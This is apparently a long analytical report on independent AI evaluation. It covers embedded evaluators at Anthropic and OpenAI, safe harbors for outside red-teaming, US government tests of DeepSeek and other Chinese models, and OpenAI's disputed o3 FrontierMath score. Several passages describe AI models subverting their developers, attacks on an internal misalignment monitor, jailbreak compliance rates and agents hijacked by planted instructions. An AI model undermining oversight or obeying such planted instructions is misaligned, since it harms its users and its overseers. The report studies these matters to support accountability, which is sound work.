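The Hugging Face attack made such access a much more public issue. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, whatever its competitors did.

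OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. By September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum could also cite posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedded evaluation.

The third promise was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, the accord is much weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised, because a company could keep it by hiring a respected outsider to run a week of tests before each release.

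Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR and Apollo Research, which had tested OpenAI's models before; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyzes the internal workings of AI models.

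### What the companies agreed to

The METR team at Anthropic has six people. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic on the team's terms. The team has company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. The company compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

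OpenAI has instead agreed on a separate project with each evaluator. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for attempts by models to undermine the methods for controlling them or their successors. METR will search for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

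Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | A separate topic for each evaluator |
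| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and, for some evaluators, staff |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce |
| Payment | METR accepts none | METR and Transluce accept none, but OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | OpenAI can request it for confidential information (Apollo Research) or for intellectual property and other non-public information (Transluce) |
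| Delay | Anthropic can check for redactions first | OpenAI sees Transluce's report before release, and its general principles for assessors include time to fix problems |
| Veto | None | Transluce has editorial control, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Saying that something is missing | METR can describe the redactions and say whether it thinks them justified | Apollo Research and Transluce can say how redactions affected their conclusions |

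*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out its principles in September. Giving a company time to fix problems before publication is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker, but harder to justify when the finding is that the company's tests are poor, since publishing that endangers nobody.

The restriction on internal models is the most damaging of OpenAI's terms. Transluce will study at least one internal model, but it can only tell the public about released ones. Harm during internal use was one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside companies, yet it is what the public will hear least about from Transluce. The restriction has less effect on OpenAI's own oversight, because the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take a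 dispute directly to the committee.

Apollo Research has a different problem. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it by other means. This protects OpenAI from office rumors, but it also keeps an employee's embarrassing report from the public if no documents support it and OpenAI does not confirm it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

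In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It had also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR could therefore manage financially without a developer's goodwill, but it would lose the access this work depends on.

### How the terms compare with what evaluators had asked for

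Within a week of Altman's pledge, evaluators and academics had proposed conditions for such access. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18 lists five minimum conditions and has more than 100 signatories, including the heads of several evaluation organizations.

Besides independence, the signatories want companies to use several evaluators with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. OpenAI does well here, with four organizations working on different problems. Anthropic also has more than one evaluator, but only METR has the employee-like access announced in October.

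The letter's standard for transparency would allow redactions only temporarily and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's narrow categories come fairly close to that standard. Transluce's agreement also covers "other non-public information", which could include almost anything an evaluator learns inside the company.

The signatories ask for access equivalent to a highly privileged employee's, including private conversations with relevant staff. METR's access at Anthropic seems close to this. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, although the agreed grounds for screening are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

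The remaining condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it whenever it likes. If so, the comparison with bank examiners fails in an important way, because a bank can't send its examiner home for writing an unwelcome report, and the regulator can order the bank to change. Some members of Congress want to put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would fix this weakness, but no such law exists yet.

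GovAI, a research organization, published a second proposal on September 21. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* divides the design of these arrangements into seven questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. Charnock and seven co-authors recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. They would start with how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

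OpenAI's projects cover alignment and monitoring but seem to give less attention to permissions. Their short duration is a larger gap. In a six-week project, evaluators can describe a company's practices in December but can't show whether they hold up in March, when staff may be hurrying to release a new model. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, with deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

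### Testing stated claims about safety

Apollo Research has a more specific method, which is to take a set of claims about safety and look for evidence against each one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess at OpenAI:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning working covertly against their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
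3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If models can plan an attack without leaving a trace in their reasoning, a search of internal records that finds no sign of an attack is weak evidence that none happened.

Even with good detection, it is hard to show that something rare has never occurred. Suppose Apollo Research checked 3,000 randomly chosen records and found no subversion. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, so if OpenAI's models had done a million tasks, up to about 1,000 could have involved subversion. A search aimed at suspicious records should do better than a random one, but readers would need to know how the evaluators chose what to read.

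Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that verification should come first. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should instead act more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much evidence as possible. This is a good objection to checking whatever a company says, but it applies less to Apollo Research's four claims, which are specific enough that one clear case of attempted subversion during internal use would disprove the third.

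### Did OpenAI do what Altman promised?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the OpenAI agreements. He considers the evaluators credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that OpenAI allowed them voluntarily. But he argues that the terms do not meet the pledge Altman made on September 12. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat to the easier promise, though he hopes the pilots will lead to something better.

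NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from other researchers. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

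This is a serious limitation because employees can tell an evaluator which questions to ask, and employees who are worried may be the least willing to talk once the company knows about the conversation. Access to documents doesn't fully make up for this, since an evaluator has to know that a document exists before asking for it.

According to NPR, OpenAI responded that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing key safety claims.

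The defense is partly fair, since an evaluator with a narrow question may need a particular training record much more than it needs Slack. But Altman had promised "employee-like access", and employees are not usually limited to speaking with approved colleagues. OpenAI had not kept the promise by the end of November. A second stage is planned for 2027, so it is too early to conclude that the company has abandoned it.

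It is unclear whether Goodfire's role counts as outside evaluation. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but help with debugging is a service to the developer rather than a check on its claims.

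### What the evaluators have published so far

Most of the results so far come from METR. On October 22 it published a report on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, attacked OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behavior. They found several new vulnerabilities. On October 20, METR had published a review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

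Two more documents followed on November 5, both about whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI systems take over building their successors, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can make the systems safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

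*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, and the private version helps to explain the disagreement. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

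The public statement was consistent with that central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to 2, or that Anthropic was unsure whether it was above or below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This is a clear example of what deeper access can add, because an outsider testing the finished model could not have learned what the statement left out, however precisely they measured the model's abilities.

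According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved in the other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), judged that progress on well-specified tasks had probably sped up about twofold. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

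For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced on October 15. The older terms may still have applied, since this is probably the risk assessment that METR lists as running from August to October. If so, the next report should contain considerably more evidence. If it doesn't, the new categories allow more redaction than the announcement suggested.

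The November agreements at OpenAI have produced little so far. Transluce planned to begin its six weeks of work in early December, and Apollo Research's four months will run into 2027, with two public reports planned.

### What the public gives up

Outsiders can't repeat METR's assessment of Anthropic as they could a published test of a downloadable model. The assessment is better informed, but readers have to trust the people who made it.

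The public loses more when the hidden evidence is open to interpretation. If a log shows that a model broke into another company's network, most experts would interpret it the same way, so little is lost if only one of them sees it. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence about Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain about it. Other experts might well reach a different conclusion in a case like this.

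Cotra therefore wants readers to have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, not that their scientific judgment is sound. Publishing the evidence would let other companies copy methods that work, bring in scientists who don't profit from faster AI development, and make it easier to recognize lenient evaluators. She accepts that trade secrets and limited time make full publication impossible. Even METR's Hugging Face report, which she offers as a good example, had an appendix on methods but didn't include the prompts or code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

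Companies have real secrets to protect, and evaluators can leak them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Keeping security weaknesses secret also protects the public. A company that hides how fast its research is accelerating is mostly protecting its lead, although Anthropic can reasonably reply that helping its rivals go faster would be dangerous too.

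The earlier example with invented numbers gives a rough idea of whether the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose that, with ordinary outside testing, 40% of unsafe models get a reassuring report, and a reader of such a report should be 70% confident that the model is safe. If an embedded evaluator cuts the 40% to 5%, the reader's confidence should rise to 95%. Now suppose the reader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the evaluator is too friendly with the company for the extra access to make any difference. The average rate of false reassurance is then 12%, so even this fairly suspicious reader should be about 89% confident, well above the 70% from ordinary outside testing.

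Gyges would put the chance of undue friendliness much higher than one in five. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. However, METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and questioned whether its models were below a warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But both times it agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that the risk is high.

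## Outsiders who test without an invitation

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators that work inside them, including METR and Apollo Research. Academics, journalists, artists and sometimes governments also test AI models without an invitation, usually after release. They have much less access, but the developer doesn't choose them, set their topic or edit their findings.

Uninvited testing matters most for questions that a developer would rather not pay anyone to investigate. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes an artist who found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". A company worried about copyright claims has little reason to commission that test. Uninvited researchers have also found weaknesses that developers may not have thought to look for, such as safeguards that fail in less common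 languages.

When a developer selects its evaluators, they may ask a narrower range of questions, even if they are all honest. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* notes that OpenAI vets the members of its testing network, commissions their projects and uses some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into its access programs. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an essay from an American advocacy group, warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. Uninvited testers have motives too. For example, a newspaper suing a developer wants its test to find copying.

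### What gets in their way

In 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all had terms of service that prohibited much of this testing. The terms were meant to stop misuse, but the direct way to test whether a model will help with fraud is to ask it to. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) adds that the rules differ greatly between companies. Anthropic's terms could hinder research on detecting emotions, and its rule against deceptive techniques leaves psychologists unsure whether they can use its models in experiments that involve deception, a common method in their field.

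A company can enforce its terms by suspending the researcher's account, which may also end the researcher's other work. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reasons. Midjourney suspended the artist repeatedly. Users suspended this way quickly lose hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses make it hard to sign up again.

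A company could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues' examples come mostly from ordinary computer security, but OpenAI tried to get a New York Times lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research on its model was hacking. Midjourney's terms warned users whose deliberate copyright infringement cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

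Other obstacles are technical. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), which is about health chatbots, lists usage limits, bot detection and CAPTCHAs as barriers to testing the product that consumers use. Researchers can more easily send questions through an API, the interface for software developers, but may miss behavior that depends on a user's history or the product's safety filters. Developers also change and withdraw models. If someone later repeats a critic's test and gets a different result, the developer may have fixed the problem, or the critic may have been wrong.

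Nobody knows how much research these obstacles have prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they missed anyone who gave up. They also acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to punish good-faith testing. Their proposal extends a practice from computer security, where some companies already protect people who look for flaws and report them responsibly.

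The legal half is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's disclosure policy. The company would treat their work as authorized, waive any conflicting terms of service, and make no claim against them for bypassing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues consider it especially important that the company not have sole discretion over who counts as acting in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that discretion in their existing policies for security research.

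A researcher with this protection could still lose their account, so the technical half covers suspensions. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith research, offer independent review of research proposals, and provide a transparent appeals process. It would reinstate wrongly suspended researchers, and could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

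In return, researchers would avoid harming users or exposing private data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise would not protect them from criminal charges, which matters for tests of whether a model will produce illegal images. It also depends on the disclosure policy, which the developer writes, so a developer could undermine a generous safe harbor with strict rules on publication.

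In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group addressed what should happen after someone finds a flaw. They proposed standard flaw reports, company disclosure programs that cover much more than security bugs, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone a flaw might affect. Sharing reports would help because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's.

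### Telling researchers from attackers

Developers have good reasons to be cautious. A request for help making a virus looks the same whether it comes from a biologist checking the safeguards or someone planning an attack. Companies also want to stop rivals from copying their models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information to detect competitors who extract a model's outputs in violation of its terms. A researcher who sends a model thousands of test questions could easily look like one of these competitors.

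Longpre and colleagues offer two ways to tell researchers from attackers. Universities or nonprofits could review researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's own account, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could review a suspension afterwards, with independent oversight. The safe harbor depends on what people do, so an attacker would gain no legal protection by claiming to be a researcher.

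Review after the fact is probably good enough for research on bias or copyright. It is much weaker for research on weapons, because reviewers can't take back a dangerous answer after discovering that the person who asked for it lied. Advance review makes more sense there. Researchers would again need permission, but it would come from a university rather than the company under test, which is an improvement as long as the company doesn't accept approval only from friendly universities.

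### Which developers have adopted such terms

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. In a shorter article with the same title as their paper, Longpre and colleagues also credit Cohere with allowing stress tests and adversarial attacks, but without an explicit legal promise. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

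In 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting software flaws, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that any of its clients can adopt. A company that adopts it declares good-faith AI research to be "authorized activity that is protected from adversarial legal ...". The company also agrees to exempt such research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis" and not to sue or report researchers, even for bypassing technical protections. The statement covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" but excludes copying a system to build a competing product.

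The statement covers most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal but little of the technical half, since it has no appeals process or promise to restore accounts. It also doesn't specify who decides whether research was in good faith. CyberScoop named no AI developer that had adopted the statement, and observed that OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep tighter control over outside security research. Under its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing.

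OpenAI has instead expanded its rewards for people who report problems. On March 25, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. But it excludes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI occasionally runs private programs for some jailbreaks, including ones on biological risk, and researchers have to apply. So someone who wants to check OpenAI's claims about its biological safeguards will probably still need the company's approval.

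### How the US government tested DeepSeek

Most of these obstacles disappear when a developer lets people download a model's weights. Testers can run their own copy, which the developer can't change or take away, and can examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. In 2024 many researchers were already working on Meta's Llama 2 for this reason. They still needed to read the license, because Meta could end their rights if they used the model's outputs in a copyright lawsuit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, imposed far fewer conditions on its R1 model, which it released under a permissive license that allows broad use and modification. (Open weights don't guarantee openness about anything else: according to Wan and colleagues, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points out of 100 on the 2025 transparency index.)

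On September 30, 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's consent, because the company had released the weights of all three DeepSeek models.

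NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. One American model, identified in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) as GPT-5-mini, performed about as well as the best DeepSeek model for 35% less.

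CAISI published a 69-page report, so its third-party evaluation was also a demonstration. Anyone with enough computing power could download the same weights and repeat the public benchmarks, but not the private ones.

### The objection that the tester had a stake

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the Trump administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

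Hartford, who makes AI models without safety restrictions, calls CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek "a political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since the comparison included gpt-oss. But he is right to criticize the choice of tests, because CAISI looked for Chinese government narratives and not for American ones, and readers can't check its private benchmarks. He also objects that the government didn't clearly separate using DeepSeek's servers in China from running the weights on one's own computer, which doesn't carry the risk of sending data to China.

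False scores on the public benchmarks would have been a risky way to favor American companies, because DeepSeek or anyone else could have exposed them. The choice of questions and the tone of the announcement are harder to check. Chinese models looked better on other measures. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that several Chinese models were tied with the best American ones for first place that December on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. They caution that developers can game such rankings, and that CAISI had found many leading models scoring differently in independent tests than in their developers' reports.

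### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows why an independent choice of tests matters. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which answers part of the objection about selection, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gap appeared on tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

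| Benchmark | In DeepSeek's report? | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | Yes | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | Partly shared | 46% | 63% |

One possible explanation is that DeepSeek had trained on material resembling the well-known public questions. That can't easily explain the hacking result, because the hacking questions are public too. DeepSeek may instead have reported the subjects in which its model was strongest. CAISI also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which would be surprising if CAISI were determined to make DeepSeek look bad.

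The July evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, went further because Z.ai had reported no results on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers all three. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused in a set of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

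CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's API. It made some effort to be fair, using Z.ai's recommended settings and a custom prompt without which the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. It acknowledged that Z.ai's API might give different results, particularly on safeguards. CAISI tested the American models with their additional safety filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, as someone running the weights themselves would use it. The comparison is fair for that use, but it may understate the protection in Z.ai's own product. People who run the weights can also remove the model's tendency to refuse, so even a good safeguard score would offer limited reassurance.

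Testers have fewer options before a model's weights are released. CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 after its launch on July 16, 2026, but before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited which tests they ran. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

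CAISI has since become less open about how often Chinese models agree with Communist Party talking points. In December 2025, it reported that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. Its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 have no such figures. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing them and cited press reports that it had been blocked from releasing some of its assessments. If the press reports are right, CAISI needed its own government's permission to publish, even though it could test Chinese models without their developers' permission. Other researchers can download the same weights and run their own censorship tests.

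## Reproducing a capability score: OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Outsiders can't download a closed model, as they can DeepSeek's models, so they have to wait for access before they can repeat the developer's test. The version they get may not be the one the developer tested.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, no earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, tested the released model and found that it solved about 10%.

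FrontierMath scores should be easy to agree on, because each answer is usually a number or formula that software can check. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI keeps the problems unpublished so that they stay out of training data.

### Why the scores might differ

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, dates Epoch AI's result to April 18 and points out that both the model and the test could have changed since December. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test, so it could only guess at why the scores differed. Its notes on the benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, also suggest that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more computation.

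| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |
| Model | A preview that was never released | The public version |
| Problems | 180, from November 2024 | 290, from February 2025 |
| Scaffold | Internal to OpenAI | Epoch AI's own, which lets the model run Python code |
| Computation | Unknown to Epoch AI | Apparently up to about 100,000 tokens per problem |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two scores. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of that share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For OpenAI's result this is √(0.252 × 0.748 / 180), or about 3.2 percentage points, and for Epoch AI's it is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 290), or about 1.8. The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or about 3.7 points. The difference is 15.2 points, or about four standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that big less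 than once in 10,000 tries.

The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap either. In December, o3 solved about 45 of the 180 problems. If the larger set still included all 45, o3 would have scored nearly 16% on it even if it had failed all the others. The added problems may have been harder, but that would explain the drop to 10% only if Epoch AI had also removed many of the problems o3 could solve.

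There is better evidence that the model had changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes tests of abstract reasoning, had also tested the December preview. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers could not get as much computation as the preview had used. On the foundation's ARC-AGI-1 test, the preview had scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with much more. The released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. Part of that drop may be because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released model on it directly.

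The amount of computation could matter a lot on FrontierMath too. Epoch AI now allows a model 1,000,000 tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) per problem. It raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out, so o3, tested earlier, seems to have had only about 100,000. OpenAI may have let the preview work for much longer or make several attempts. Extra attempts can raise a score even when the model is no better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 especially hard problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Counting every problem solved in either run gives eight, which raises the score from 13% to 17%.

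Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold on a software engineering benchmark changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

A smaller model, o3-mini, had a similar gap. When OpenAI (2025) released it in January 2025, the company wrote that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool, and called the figure provisional. Epoch AI got 11%. Epoch AI's set-up also provides Python, and OpenAI's figure did not describe a months-old preview, so the scaffold and the amount of computation seem likelier causes. For both models, OpenAI had also published a second score of 10% or less, close to Epoch AI's.

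OpenAI's 25.2% was therefore probably a real measurement of what o3 could do under very favorable conditions. Those conditions were not available to customers. Outsiders can't work out how much each cause contributed without knowing OpenAI's set-up, and they can't repeat the December test now because the preview never went on sale.

The 10% score is more useful to a customer, but someone worried about dangerous capabilities should pay more attention to the 25%, because it is closer to the most the model could do with good elicitation.

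### Who had seen the problems

Critics suspected a less innocent explanation, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI can test any company's models on them, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

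Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before it introduced the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. On the day of that announcement, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its "support" in a new footnote to its paper, but did not mention there that OpenAI could see the problems.

That came out in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and blamed the contract for the delay. The contract was only a partial excuse, since Epoch AI later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

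Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025) takes its title from Gary Marcus's reaction to OpenAI's presentation of o3. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wanted OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems held back from OpenAI.

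Outsiders can't easily check a verbal promise, and this one also left OpenAI with an advantage that doesn't involve training. A company that has the problems and answers can run the test as often as it likes while choosing between versions of a model or improving its scaffold. The final score will then be somewhat inflated, even if the model never saw any of the problems in training.

Still, the April result is some evidence against the worst suspicion, that OpenAI trained the released o3 on the answers. A model trained that way should have done well under almost any scaffold, but o3 scored about 10% on a set for which OpenAI had most of the solutions. The result doesn't rule out such training for the preview, which was a different model.

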